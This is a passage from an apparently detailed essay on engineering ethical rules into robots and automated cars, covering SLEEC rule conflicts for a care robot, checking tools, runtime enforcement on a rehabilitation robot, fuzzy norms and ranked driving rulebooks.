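| 1 | The smoke alarm sounds | R2 requires a call by minute 3 |
| 3 | R2's deadline arrives | A call breaks R3, and no call breaks R2 |
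| 4 | R3's ban ends | A call is now too late for R2 |

The four-minute ban comes from Calinescu and colleagues' table of rules. Their prose gives it as three minutes.

If the alarm sounds at minute a, the robot has until minute a + 2 to make the call. If a + 2 ≤ 4, the ban covers that whole period, so the rules conflict whenever the alarm sounds within two minutes of the fall. If it sounds at minute 2.5, the robot can wait for the ban to end at minute 4 and still call before minute 4.5. Each rule is sensible alone, and testing a fall and a fire separately would not reveal the conflict.

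Calinescu and colleagues suggest cutting the ban to one minute. With that change, the robot can call between minute 1 and minute 2 even if the alarm sounds at the moment of the fall. Any ban shorter than two minutes would have the same effect.

This repair works when the fall comes before the alarm, but the rules can still conflict when the alarm comes first. Suppose the alarm sounds at minute 0, and the robot has not yet called when the person falls at minute 1.5 and refuses help. R2 requires a call by minute 2, but the new ban runs until minute 2.5. A robot that called as soon as it heard the alarm would avoid this conflict, but R2 allows it to wait.

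The fall rule for Getir Yaman and colleagues' dressing robot has another defeater, "unless emergency", which would help here. In the formal version of the language, a rule's conditions are checked at the moment it is triggered. The defeater would therefore prevent the ban if the alarm was already sounding when the fall occurred, but it would not lift a ban that had already begun. ALMI could use this defeater together with the shorter ban.

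### What the shorter ban costs

The repair also gives a refusal less weight. Under the original R3, if a conscious person refused help, the robot had to wait four minutes before it could call. The repaired rule cuts the wait to one minute. After that, nothing in the rule stops the robot from calling, even if there is no smoke and the person still refuses because she feels foolish about slipping and wants a few minutes to get up by herself. The shorter wait applies to everyone who refuses help after a fall, because a few falls may coincide with a fire.

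Ending the ban when there is smoke would serve her better. She refused help only for the fall, and a fire may also endanger her neighbours. But this fix requires more than changing the ban's length, because R3's conditions are assessed as they were when she fell. Calinescu and colleagues present the shorter ban as only one way to resolve the conflict. The stakeholders should know a solution's drawbacks before choosing it, and they would not learn these from a report that the conflict is gone.

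A long ban is also dangerous, because the person may be confused, or may have broken a hip and not want to make a fuss. Once the ban ends, R3 allows the robot to call but doesn't require it to call or ask again. If the person refuses at minute 0 and loses consciousness at minute 3, R3 requires no call unless the robot registers a new fall. Requiring the robot to ask again when the ban ends would protect both her choice and her safety better than any fixed ban length alone.

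### The person who cannot answer

The other fault in R3 concerns people who are already unconscious when the robot finds them. They can't assent, so R3 treats their silence as a refusal and forbids the call. Calinescu and colleagues conclude that the robot could never call emergency services for them. Read strictly, though, R3 allows a call after the four minutes but never requires one, so the robot has no duty to get help for the people who most need it.

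They repair this by adding a measure of whether the user is responsive. The ban now applies only if she does not assent and is responsive. With both repairs, the rule changes as follows:

| The person on the floor | Original R3 | Repaired R3 |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees to a call | Call within four minutes | Call within four minutes |
| Responds but does not agree | No call for four minutes | No call for one minute |
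| Does not respond | No call for four minutes | Call within four minutes |

The team must now return to the first stage, because the robot needs a way to obtain the new measure. Calinescu and colleagues suggest that it ask "Are you okay?" and use a deep-learning system to detect a response. If the system mistakes a voice on the radio for an answer, the robot may leave an unconscious person without help. The robot will call for help against the person's wishes if the system misses a mumbled "no". This second mistake is usually much less serious, so the designers should set the system to treat doubtful cases as unresponsive.

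### Two ways to check a set of rules

Calinescu and colleagues describe two tools for the third stage. SLEEC-TK compares rules in pairs. It translates each rule into a process in tock-CSP, a mathematical notation for sequences of events in which a "tock" marks one unit of time. It then runs the two processes in parallel, and a model checker searches for a point where the rules block each other, so that either no event can occur or only time can pass.

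SLEEC-TK also looks for redundancy, where obeying one rule guarantees obeying another. In an example from Getir Yaman and colleagues, one rule requires a firefighting drone to sound an alarm when it starts filming near a person, and another requires the same alarm within two seconds, so the first rule adds nothing. A redundant rule does no harm by itself, but if somebody later changes one rule and forgets the other, the two may conflict.

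LEGOS-SLEEC examines the whole set of rules at once. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, define its checks in terms of the behaviours that the rules allow. A behaviour here is a timed sequence of events and readings. Write L(R) for all the behaviours that obey every rule in the set R. Then:

- A rule has a conflict if some situation triggers it and no continuation obeys all the rules.
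- A rule r is redundant if removing it allows nothing new: L(R without r) = L(R).
- The set is insufficient against an undesirable behaviour c if the rules still allow it: L(R) ∩ L(c) ≠ ∅.
- The set is over-restrictive for a desirable behaviour p if the rules rule it out: L(R) ∩ L(p) = ∅.

The tool turns each of these into a question for a logic solver, which either finds a behaviour that meets all the conditions or proves that none exists. Suppose one rule requires a robot to call support within 10 minutes of a fall, and another requires it to leave the user within 15 minutes of that call. The robot must leave within 25 minutes of the fall. If its purpose includes staying with the user for at least 30 minutes after a fall, the rules are over-restrictive, even though they don't conflict with each other.

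Some faults appear only when three or more rules are considered together. In another of Feng and colleagues' examples, one rule requires the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request. A second requires it to signal at once that it will open them, and a third requires it to open them within 20 minutes of the signal. The second and third rules together make the first redundant, but neither does alone, so checking the rules in pairs would miss the redundancy.

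The pairwise method also has advantages. The experts who worked with Getir Yaman and colleagues found it easier to consider two rules at a time than a long list. The pairwise method also needs no extra input, whereas LEGOS-SLEEC can find an over-restrictive or insufficient set only if somebody has written down what the robot should achieve or prevent. Feng and colleagues recorded no over-restrictive rules among ALMI's 39, and the problem with the unconscious person appears only if "call for help when a fallen person does not respond" is listed as a purpose. LEGOS-SLEEC can also miss conflicts in which no rule directly blocks another's response.

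The same rule may even mean different things in the two tools. R1 sets no time limit for reminding a busy user about her meal. In Getir Yaman and colleagues' version of the language, a response without a limit may come at any time, so a robot that waited until midnight would comply. In Feng and colleagues' notation, an omitted limit means zero, so the robot would have to issue the reminder event at once. A team that uses both tools should write out every limit.

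*Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) recommends resolving conflicts before looking for insufficient or over-restrictive rules. If two rules conflict in some situation, no behaviour satisfies both, so L(R) contains no behaviours for that situation. A check for undesirable behaviour would then find none, even though the robot still has to do something when the situation arises.

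People who are not engineers need to understand the results, because they have to decide on the repairs. SLEEC-TK's raw output is a string of events and tocks, and *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) describes software that uses a language model to explain it. In *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues instead cut irrelevant sensor readings from that tool's reports and added an editor that completes rules as people type. A philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer each resolved faults faster with the new version, but the trial was small, and each person worked on different rules with the old version than with the new one. The paper's examples include ALMI's conflict between the fall and the smoke alarm, so both SLEEC-TK and LEGOS-SLEEC can find it.

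### Building the rules into the robot

In the fourth stage, engineers connect each term in the rules to something in the robot. "Human on floor" becomes the output of a fall detector, and "human assents" becomes the result of a short conversation. They also label the training data so the robot learns to distinguish, for example, a fall with assent from one without. They then add guardrails, software that monitors the robot and blocks actions that would break a rule. This is a form of runtime enforcement, which *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) applies to SLEEC rules.

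Calinescu and colleagues' description of ALMI's guardrail omits the check for responsiveness in their repaired rules. As described, the guardrail blocks an emergency call unless the person assents or there is a higher-priority event, such as a smoke alarm. An engineer who followed this description literally would bring back the fault that affects unconscious people.

The exception for smoke alarms is a good idea, and it would have made the shorter ban unnecessary. But it appears only in the guardrail, not in the rules that the tools checked. Calinescu and colleagues list linking abstract norms to low-level robot actions as an unsolved problem, and their example shows how easily a condition can be lost in moving between the two.

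### A kitchen task that delays the call

The fifth stage checks whether the robot's design obeys the rules. The engineers draw the control software in RoboChart, a diagram language for robots, and a tool translates the diagram into tock-CSP. The model checker then compares the design with one rule at a time. It ignores events that are not in the rule and checks that the rule allows every remaining sequence of events, including its timing and readings.

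Calinescu and colleagues imagine a team that has accidentally designed ALMI to finish its current task before it responds to an emergency. The checker finds this sequence, in which each tock is one minute:

1. The robot tells the user that it is mealtime and goes to fetch the ingredients.
2. The user falls. This is minute 0 for R3.
3. At minute 3 the robot abandons the ingredients.
4. At minute 5 it registers that the user agrees to a call, and calls emergency support.

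R3 allowed four minutes, so the call came a minute late. No one disagreed about principles, since the user wanted help and the robot did call. The design broke an ethical rule because it was too slow, and it was slow because its engineers had put finishing a task ahead of responding to a fall. They now have to change the design so that dropping a non-critical task no longer delays the response.

If she had fallen while the robot stood idle, it would have responded at once. Once the RoboChart model passes the check, existing tools can generate code from it, which is less likely to introduce mistakes than writing the program by hand.

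### Faults in other sets of rules

Both teams tried their tools on other systems, and the table gives the number of faults they found. SLEEC-TK does not check for over-restrictive or insufficient rules, and its figures count pairs of rules.

| Rules and tool | Rules | Conflicts | Redundancies | Over-restrictive | Insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine systems, LEGOS-SLEEC | 233 | 20 | 8 | 2 | 38 |
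| ALMI alone, LEGOS-SLEEC | 39 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Firefighting drone, SLEEC-TK | 17 | 8 | 22 | – | – |
| Dressing robot, SLEEC-TK | 21 | 3 | 6 | – | – |

The figures for the nine systems come from Feng and colleagues' detailed results and add up to 68, although their abstract gives a total of 62. Kolyakov and colleagues later reported 40 issues for 233 rules. The systems included a forest-protection drone, a hospital triage assistant and factory robots. Eight of the paper's authors, including an ethicist, a lawyer and a psychologist, wrote the rules, and other authors developed the tool. The rule writers had carefully reviewed everything by hand before the tool ran and had missed the 20 conflicts. Most of these conflicts arose only when two or three of dozens of readings took particular values, as with the fall and the smoke.

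The rules were insufficient in all nine systems, which suggests that people who write rules forget cases more often than they write rules that conflict. About 60% of the changes made to repair the rules added a rule, and 10% removed one. Each addition can cause a new conflict, so the team has to run the checks again. With LEGOS-SLEEC, the checks took less than a minute per system.

SLEEC-TK is slower. It can skip pairs of rules that share no events, which left 49 of the 210 possible pairs among the dressing robot's 21 rules to check. Checking these for conflicts and redundancies took less than 40 minutes. When Getir Yaman and colleagues multiplied every deadline by eight, the redundancy check on the full set did not finish within six hours.

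Many of the faults that SLEEC-TK found were clerical. In the dressing robot's rules, the conflicts arose mainly because different experts had used different names for the same capability. Other results raised questions of value. Feng and colleagues' stakeholders had to discuss, for instance, whether it would be bad for a patient to disconnect the sensors that track her health. People have to decide whether the rules should allow this, even when a tool can detect that they do. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) translates SLEEC rules into standard logic so that ordinary solvers can process them, but it still describes an ethical review of the whole system as essential.

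Getir Yaman and colleagues also checked the two robots' designs. The drone broke one of the two rules they tested. When its battery ran low, it flew home even with a person nearby and signs of fire, although the rule required it to sound an alarm. The dressing robot broke one of five rules. Its engineer set a one-minute deadline for calling support after a fall, but another rule gave the user two minutes to agree to a second attempt at dressing before the robot called anyone. A domain expert judged the one-minute deadline too strict, so the engineers had to relax it.

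These checks covered only part of each set of rules. After the repairs, the drone had nine rules and the dressing robot had 16, but most of them concerned capabilities that the models did not include. Passing the check therefore shows only that a design satisfies the rules about capabilities in its model.

### When cancelling is the right result

Calinescu and colleagues allow the project to be cancelled at any stage. The stakeholders may fail to agree on the rules. The rules may require a capability that is too expensive or doesn't exist yet, such as a reliable way to tell whether a fallen person is conscious. Or the team may remove so many objectionable capabilities that the robot is no longer useful. The researchers count cancellation as a positive outcome because it keeps a robot that could violate people's norms out of their homes and may show regulators and engineers what is missing.

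This gives the process some force. A team that must deliver a robot will be tempted to weaken a rule until the design passes, and the ban in R3 shows that a small change can be enough. Disagreement is also easier to find early. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) proposes writing human values down as goals beside the system's technical goals before deriving any rules, so that stakeholders can negotiate conflicts during design. The paper demonstrates this on a network of medical sensors that patients wear. Whether the stakeholders are the right people to settle such conflicts is a separate question.

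Cancelling the project can also do harm, because a woman who lives alone and would otherwise have had ALMI is left with nobody to call for help when she falls. A robot that sometimes calls against her wishes may still be better for her than no robot, and she might well choose it if asked. In their five stages, Calinescu and colleagues compare the robot with its rules but not with the care she would get without it.

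## A rehabilitation robot held to its rules while it works

The tools in the ALMI study examine a robot's rules and design before it enters a home, but the robot must still be made to obey those rules once it is there. In *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) proposed a separate program that watches the robot and overrides its plans when a SLEEC rule applies. They called the process SLEEC@run.time and explained it using a firefighting drone as an example. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, the same six researchers built the program and tried it on a humanoid robot for a rehabilitation centre that treats people with diabetes.

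The robot guides patients through exercises, brings meals that fit their diets, and reads their heart rate, activity and glucose trends from a smartwatch. Nine SLEEC rules limit how it does these tasks. The team noted which principles each default and exception serves and which it sacrifices. For instance, refusing a patient food between meals serves the principle of avoiding harm but sacrifices her dignity and autonomy.

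### The same mechanism on a drone

Engineers already use runtime enforcement for ordinary performance bounds. In *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, de Niza, Andersson and Moreno kept a small drone inside a virtual fence in their laboratory. A program called an enforcer checked each command before it reached the drone and replaced any unsafe command with a safe one.

A drone can't stop instantly, so the enforcer has to act before the drone reaches the fence. If the drone can drift 0.5 m before a correction takes effect and travel 0.2 m between checks, the enforcer takes over when the drone is 0.7 m from the fence. The enforcer is small enough that engineers can prove it keeps the drone inside the fence. They don't have to verify the rest of the software, which may include machine learning that nobody can verify.

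Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues use the same modelling tools as the rehabilitation team to keep an automated driving agent from colliding with other traffic on a highway. The mechanism therefore works for both ethical and conventional bounds. It is harder to say which states an ethical enforcer should keep the robot in.

### Three regions

The team's answer is an ethics state space, a map of every situation the robot can be in, reduced to the facts that matter ethically. It has three regions:

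- **Respectful.** No rule applies, so the robot can carry on.
- **Critical.** At least one rule applies. The robot's behaviour may be unacceptable, but some action can put it right.
- **Disregarding.** The robot's behaviour is unacceptable and it has no way back. This can happen because it has no rules, because its rules have a gap, or because it fails to do what a rule requires.

The enforcer is designed to move the robot from the critical region back to the respectful one. Despite its name, the critical region includes some routine situations. For example, a patient who is ready to exercise triggers the first rule, so the robot enters the critical region whenever a patient arrives for a session and leaves it by greeting them and starting the session.

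A more serious problem is that the definition of the respectful region assumes the rules are complete. If a rule is missing, no rule applies to the situation it should have covered, and the enforcer can't distinguish that situation from good behaviour. De Niza and colleagues didn't have this difficulty, because a drone's coordinates are either inside a rectangle or outside it.

### A patient who wants the door shut

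Suppose a patient arrives for her session and wants privacy, but the room is at 27°C. The rule for starting a session has a default and three exceptions:

1. If the patient is ready, greet her in her language and start the session.
2. Unless she cares about privacy, in which case greet her, close the door and start.
3. Unless the room is too warm, in which case ask her permission to keep the door open.
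4. Unless permission was not asked, in which case do nothing.

The enforcement software runs in a loop that engineers call MAPE-K, for monitor, analyse, plan and execute, with a shared store of knowledge. Here the knowledge is the set of rules. The loop is meant to handle the patient as follows:

- **Monitor.** The software collects the robot's sensor data and turns it into statements that the rules use: she is ready, she cares about privacy, the room is too warm.
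- **Analyse.** It runs an executable model of all nine rules and finds which of them apply.
- **Plan.** The model returns an obligation, which is to ask whether the door can stay open.
- **Execute.** The software translates the obligation into tasks. The robot's own task manager puts these ahead of whatever it had planned, once the robot can safely switch.

If the patient agrees, a second rule requires the robot to greet her and start the session with the door open. If she refuses, a third requires it to alert a nurse and close the door, and the session doesn't start.

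As printed, however, the rule never reaches that step. Before the robot has asked anything, permission "was not asked", so the last exception applies and the robot does nothing. The team presumably meant the exception to apply once permission had been asked, so that the robot wouldn't repeat its question while the patient was thinking. The project's own page, GSSI Robotics' *Enforcing Ethics at Runtime in Autonomous Systems*, has the same wording. The mistake is easy to miss in a rule with three exceptions, and it may be only in the text and not in the program.

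### Exceptions behind other exceptions

The order of the exceptions also matters. Write C₀ for a rule's trigger and C₁, C₂ and so on for its exceptions. The team's program chooses a response like this:

- C₀ and not C₁: the default response
- C₀ and C₁ and not C₂: the first exception's response
- C₀ and C₁ and C₂: the second exception's response

An exception therefore counts only if every earlier exception holds too. In the door rule, the robot considers the temperature only for patients who want privacy. A patient who doesn't mind being seen starts exercising at 30°C, whether or not the door is open.

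The mealtime rule shows how much this can matter. If a patient isn't ready to eat, the robot reminds her. If she is asleep, it wakes her gently and alerts a nurse if this hasn't worked within five minutes. If she is in REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams, it lets her sleep and informs a nurse. The last exception covers hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low blood sugar, and requires the robot to alert a nurse. Now take three patients who are all at risk of hypoglycaemia and not ready for their meal:

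| Patient at risk | What the rule requires |
|---|---|
| Awake | Remind her to eat |
| Asleep, but not in REM sleep | Try to wake her, and alert a nurse if this fails within five minutes |
| In REM sleep | Alert a nurse |

Only the dreaming patient gets a nurse straight away. It's hard to believe that anybody wanted this.

Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Context-Oriented Programming to Implement Normative Rules in Autonomous Systems*, describe the active exception as the last one whose condition holds. By that description, the rule would bring a nurse to all three patients. But their formula, like the program above, also requires all the earlier conditions to hold. A nurse reading the rule in English and a programmer reading the formula could both approve it but expect different things from the robot. Casadei and colleagues' own design has no separate enforcer, but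 the ambiguity remains. The developer writes several versions of each task, one for the default and one for each exception, and the robot switches between them as circumstances change.

The team deliberately ordered the exercise rule so that when a patient stops after too few repetitions, the robot first encourages her, then asks how she is, and only then considers whether she has a physical problem. This is meant to distinguish a lack of motivation from an injury without interrupting the session unnecessarily. Under the exercise rule alone, a patient who completes all her repetitions and then feels a pain in her chest gets a minute's rest and the next exercise. The team says that severe problems belong in the robot's ordinary software, outside the SLEEC rules. That is reasonable, but it means that the ethical enforcer doesn't check some of the robot's most important duties to patients.

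### What 750 correct answers show

To test the enforcer, the team generated 750 cases with random conditions, such as a warm room or a sleeping patient, and used the rules to determine what the robot should do in each. A TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot, replaced the humanoid because the team wanted a modest onboard computer and didn't want real sensors to interfere with the simulated conditions. The TurtleBot sent the conditions over Wi-Fi to a workstation running the enforcement software and recorded the commands that came back.

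The software returned the expected obligation all 750 times. The mean delay was 76.1 ms and the longest was 104 ms, too short for a patient to notice before a greeting. Running the rules took an average of 1.68 ms, and handling the data and passing it between programs took most of the rest. The team also reports a mean delay of 0.113 ms on a laptop, which is probably a slip for 0.113 seconds, since the laptop had to run the same rules and pass the same messages.

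These measurements are not guarantees. De Niza and colleagues had the same problem when the software that checked their drone's commands sometimes ran too long. They added a second enforcer that ordered the drone to hover just before each deadline passed. A care robot would need a similar default, but it is much less obvious what that should be when a patient's blood sugar is falling.

The 750 passes are good evidence that the software follows the rules as written, although how far random cases support a general claim is a statistical question. They are not evidence that the rules are right, because the expected answers came from those rules. If a rule is wrong, the expected answer is wrong in the same way and the test still passes. For example, reminding an awake patient with dangerously low blood sugar to eat would count as a success. A missing rule can't cause a failure either, because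 the team had no expected answer to compare with the robot's behaviour.

The paper concludes that the software always brought the robot back to the respectful region, which is more than the tests showed. They recorded which command the software issued, but didn't include a door for the robot to close or a patient for it to ask.

The tests also supplied every condition directly, so the robot could not misperceive anything. In the centre, it would have to judge from a watch whether a patient was in REM sleep and from a camera whether she had done eight push-ups or ten. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026), which turns laws into constraints on a robot's motion planner, treats mistakes in such judgments as measurement errors, which make the premises false even when the reasoning is sound. If the watch records light sleep as REM sleep, the enforcer will apply the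 exception for REM sleep and let the patient sleep through lunch.

### Larger rulesets and a real robot

The nine rules contain 23 clauses, counting each default and each exception as one. To see how the delay grows, the team generated 110 artificial rulesets with 10 to 60 rules and 2 to 20 clauses per rule, and ran 50 cases on each. The time needed to run the rules grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses (the fitted exponent was 2.07), so doubling the clauses makes this step take about 4.2 times as long.

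This hardly matters for rulesets of realistic size. Rulesets about as large as the rehabilitation robot's took 3 ms on average, and those about as large as a published set of 39 rules for an automated car took 15 ms. Rulesets with around 300 clauses still took less than 300 ms. The team thinks much larger rulesets are unlikely in practice. They may be right, but rulesets tend to grow as people repair them, as Feng and colleagues' did.

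The team also ran the exercise rule on ARI, a humanoid robot made by PAL Robotics. ARI displayed exercises and, when the rule required it, asked the user on its screen whether to rest, stop or continue. This was a demonstration of one rule, not a trial with patients. The prototype doesn't yet handle time limits, so it couldn't carry out an instruction such as "wake her within five minutes or alert a nurse".

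### Four experts and a consent rule

The tests can't show whether the rules are good, so two members of the team interviewed four academic experts for 60 to 90 minutes each and revised the rules as they went. One expert suggested a new rule, under which the robot encourages a patient who complains of being tired, unless she prefers to exercise in silence. Another proposed the two follow-up rules about the door.

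All four experts work in computing and had published on SLEEC rules. According to GSSI Robotics, the team chose them partly because they were available and had worked with the team before. De Sanctis and colleagues say that rules should come from ethicists, philosophers, lawyers and specialists in the field where the robot will work. One of the four does research in formal philosophy, but none is a nurse, physiotherapist or diabetes specialist, and a diabetes nurse would probably have questioned the mealtime rule.

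The experts disagreed about whether an exception to the rule on sharing patients' data serves autonomy. When somebody asks for a patient's training or medical data, the robot shares it, unless the patient hasn't consented or the person asking has no authority to see it. In that case, the robot refuses and explains why. The team had listed this exception as serving autonomy because it depends on the patient's consent. Two experts thought it preserved autonomy, but another argued that it merely meets a legal requirement. The team agreed with the latter, and the final version lists privacy and transparency but not autonomy.

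The robot behaves identically under either description, so none of the 750 tests could help decide between them. The difference would matter if someone wanted to change the rule, for example because a new law let the centre share training data with insurers without asking. The centre could then delete the consent condition if the exception only reflects the law, but should keep it if the exception protects the patient's control over her own information. The two experts in the majority seem to have the better argument, since a legal duty to obtain consent exists largely to protect people's choices, and a rule can serve both purposes.

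### How "too warm" became 26°C

The door rule says "too warm" without giving a temperature. The number appears in a line of the program:

tooWarm(t) = (t ≥ 26)

A comment beside the line reads "Above 26 Celsius", but the program also counts exactly 26°C as too warm. Below that temperature, even at 25.9°C, the robot closes the door for a patient who wants privacy and starts the session. At 26°C or above, it is supposed to ask her, and if she insists on a closed door, she gets a nurse and the session does not start.

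This turns a vague norm into something that looks exactly like a performance bound. Some conversion of this kind is unavoidable, since a thermometer measures temperature and not discomfort. Public rules also involve such conversions. According to *High Workplace Room Temperatures*, a page from Germany's occupational safety institute, BAuA, the law calls for a room temperature "beneficial to the health", and employers must take particular measures once the temperature reaches set levels. Employees can look up those levels, but a patient at the centre would have to read the source code to find the levels the robot uses.

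De Sanctis and colleagues' firefighting drone has a similar threshold. When its camera starts, the drone sounds an alarm, or flies home if a person is nearby. But if the temperature is above 35°C, the drone treats this as evidence of a fire and no longer has to fly home. On a day hotter than that, it could keep filming a bystander even though there is no fire.

Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026), in *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, object to fixing such choices at design time. They separate hard ethics, the limits that law and safety impose on everyone, from soft ethics, the choices within those limits on which reasonable people differ. They argue that designers should fix the hard ethics, but for soft ethics should specify only how the system learns people's preferences, updates its record of them and negotiates when preferences conflict. For the door rule, this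 would mean a fixed temperature above which nobody exercises. Below that temperature, the robot would go by what each patient considers too warm.

SLEEC@run.time is a partial solution, because staff can upload a new set of rules while the robot is running. They would have to check each new set for conflicts first. *Specification and Analysis of Ethical Requirements in Autonomous Systems* (Scandurra, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2026) does this with the same modelling tools. Negotiation with the patient is planned for later work.

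### Degrees of distress

Fuzzy logic offers another way to handle vague words, because it lets a statement have any degree of truth from 0 to 1. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) applies it to the dressing robot's curtain rule, which lets the robot open the curtains for an undressed user only if she is "highly distressed". Inverardi also worked on SLEEC@run.time.

A membership function gives the degree to which a word fits a measurement. For a 40-year-old, Assadi and Inverardi treat a heart rate of up to 153 beats a minute as medium and one above 180 as high. Between the two, "high" becomes gradually truer:

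high(x) = (x − 153) / (180 − 153)

At 171 beats a minute this gives 18/27, so the heart rate is high to degree about 0.67 and medium to degree about 0.33. The method does the same for age, blood pressure and body temperature. It then applies a table of rules such as "if age is old and all three readings are high, distress is high". Low, medium and high distress have the values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The final score is a weighted average of these values, where each rule's weight is the degree to which its least-satisfied condition holds.

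To keep the arithmetic short, leave out age and suppose that the user's blood pressure and temperature each fit one label completely. Suppose also that, given those readings, the table equates a medium heart rate with medium distress and a high one with high distress. Her score is

0.33 × 0.5 + 0.67 × 0.8 ≈ 0.70

Assadi and Inverardi set the cut-off at 0.6, so the robot opens the curtains. In this example, the robot keeps the curtains closed at 162 beats a minute, where the score is exactly 0.6, and opens them at 163.

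The rule again has a hard threshold, because the robot must either open the curtains or leave them closed. Likewise, if "too warm" in the warm room rose steadily from 0 at 24°C to 1 at 28°C and the robot asked its question whenever the value was at least 0.5, the threshold would be 26°C again.

Fuzzy logic adds a way to combine several readings before the robot decides, so that no single reading determines the decision. It can also take some of its numbers from the user. In Assadi and Inverardi's example, the user scores each kind of garment and chooses the total that counts as dressed. With her threshold at 0.8, a top worth 0.4 and trousers worth 0.5 count as dressed, but a sock and a hat, which total 0.23, do not. For clothes, this is better than having a programmer guess the numbers.

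Distress is harder to measure, because the readings may have another cause. A patient in a rehabilitation centre may have a heart rate of 171 because she has just finished her jumping jacks. Assadi and Inverardi worked through their method on paper and did not try it on a robot.

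## Automated cars that rank rules and share out risk

While a care robot usually has one person's wishes to respect, an automated car affects everyone near it, most of whom never agreed to share a road with it. The Technical University of Munich's page *Autonomous driving* (2023) gives the example of a car overtaking a cyclist while a lorry approaches in the other lane. If there are 4.5 m between the cyclist and the lorry and the car is 1.9 m wide, it has 2.6 m of free space to divide between them. Moving the car 10 cm further from the cyclist brings its passenger 10 cm closer to the lorry.

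A car that drives faultlessly still distributes risk. If the cyclist swerves round a pothole or the lorry drifts over the line, the car isn't at fault, but its position a second earlier affects how likely each collision is and who gets hurt. A conventional bound that keeps the car at least 1 m from everything still allows it to leave the cyclist anything from 1 m to 1.6 m. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) argues that everyday choices, such as how much room to leave, how hard to brake and how closely to follow, matter more than the occasional dilemma about whom to hit.

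### Duties as constraints and duties as costs

An early design came from Stanford University. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, start from optimal control, in which software looks for the steering and braking commands with the lowest total cost. Their simplest cost function is

J = C₁ Σ e(i)² + C₂ Σ |δ(j+1) − δ(j)|

Here e(i) is the car's distance from its intended path at moment i, and δ is the steering angle. A larger C₂ makes the steering smoother but lets the car stray further from the path.

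Gerdes and Thornton compare cost functions to consequentialism, the view that results alone make an action right or wrong. They compare constraints to deontology, which holds that some duties bind us whatever the results. They think collision avoidance should be a constraint. A designer could instead give a collision a million times the weight of a jerk of the wheel in the cost function, but this obscures which goal comes first. Such lopsided weights can also disrupt the calculation and produce extreme or rapidly changing commands.

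The car still needs a fallback for when every path hits something, so Gerdes and Thornton use soft constraints. Each rule holds absolutely as long as some plan satisfies all of them. When no plan does, the software replaces the rules with very high costs, and the sizes of those costs set the priorities. They suggest three rules, modelled on Asimov's laws:

1. Do not collide with a pedestrian or cyclist.
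2. Do not collide with another vehicle, unless avoiding it would break the first rule.
3. Do not collide with anything else, unless avoiding it would break the first or second rule.

The rules refer to collisions rather than injuries because a car can recognise a cyclist more easily than it can predict a broken leg. Gerdes and Thornton accept that a car following these rules might cause expensive property damage to spare a pedestrian a bruise. They think society might tolerate this in exchange for a clear rule.

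Gerdes and Thornton treat traffic law as a cost rather than a hard constraint, because people already do. Drivers routinely cross a double yellow line to get round a double-parked car. In one simulation, an obstacle blocks the car's lane. If the lane boundaries are hard constraints, the car stops and stays there, adding to the obstruction for traffic behind it. If they are soft, the car passes in the other lane when that is clear, or uses the shoulder. Where the driver can't see far enough ahead to overtake, they would keep the line close to a hard constraint, since an oncoming car could appear too late. How strictly the car treats a line therefore depends on whether crossing it endangers anybody.

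The simulated algorithms had already run on test vehicles. Thornton (2018), in *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, then used an experimental car on a closed course to test software that controls the car's speed near a pedestrian who might cross.

### A book of ranked rules

Drivers follow far more than three rules, and people haven't agreed on how to rank most of them. Engineers at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company owned by Aptiv, designed a format that allows for both. Their paper, *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019), defines a rule as a function that gives every possible outcome a violation score, with zero for full compliance. A speed-limit rule might count the seconds spent above 45 km/h, so a car that has to speed would do so only briefly. A rule against hurting people might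 measure the kinetic energy that a collision transfers to their bodies.

A rulebook is a set of these rules with a partial order of priority, so some pairs of rules may be unranked. Let r(x) be plan x's score on rule r, where lower is better. Plan x is at least as good as plan y if, for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-priority rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y). This means x may do worse than y on a rule only if it does better on a more important one.

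Censi and colleagues give an example with a stationary obstacle in the car's lane. The car's top priority is getting past the obstacle. Staying in lane and leaving enough clearance rank next, with neither above the other, and keeping the path short ranks last.

| Plan | Blocked | Leaves its lane | Too close to the obstacle | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: stop behind it | 1 | 0 | 1 | Shortest |
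| b: squeeze past in lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | Second |
| c: cross the line | 0 | 1 | 0 | Third |
| d: cross the line and swing wide | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longest |

Plan b beats a because taking a longer path is a lower-priority fault than getting stuck. Plan c leaves the lane, but it also beats a because it does not get stuck. Plan c beats d because it is shorter and they are otherwise equal. Neither b nor c beats the other, since each does worse on a rule without doing better on a higher-ranked one. The rulebook therefore allows either plan until a designer ranks clearance against lane keeping. The car takes c if clearance ranks higher and b if lane keeping does.

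In another case, the planner of nuTonomy's research car, a Renault Zoe, detects two vehicles about 12 m ahead. One is correctly in the opposite lane, and the other is driving the wrong way in the car's own lane. The car is travelling at 9.5 m/s and may brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needs 12.9 m to stop and can't avoid both. With a single collision rule that scores impact speed, the car swerves into the opposite lane, because the longer path gives it more room to slow down. If avoiding collisions that would be its own fault takes priority over avoiding other collisions, the car stays in its lane and hits the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed.

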